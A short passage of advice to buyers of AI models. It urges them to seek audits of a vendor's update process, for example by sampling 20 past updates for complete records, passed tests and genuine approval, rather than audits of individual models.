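Above all, buyers should find out whether the auditor will examine individual models, which the vendor will soon replace, or the way the vendor makes changes. If the auditor picks 20 past updates at random and checks whether each one had complete records, passed its tests and received a genuine approval, the findings would also help buyers judge how the vendor will handle the next update. Buyers who want that kind of audit should ask for it now, while the companies are still agreeing on its scope.
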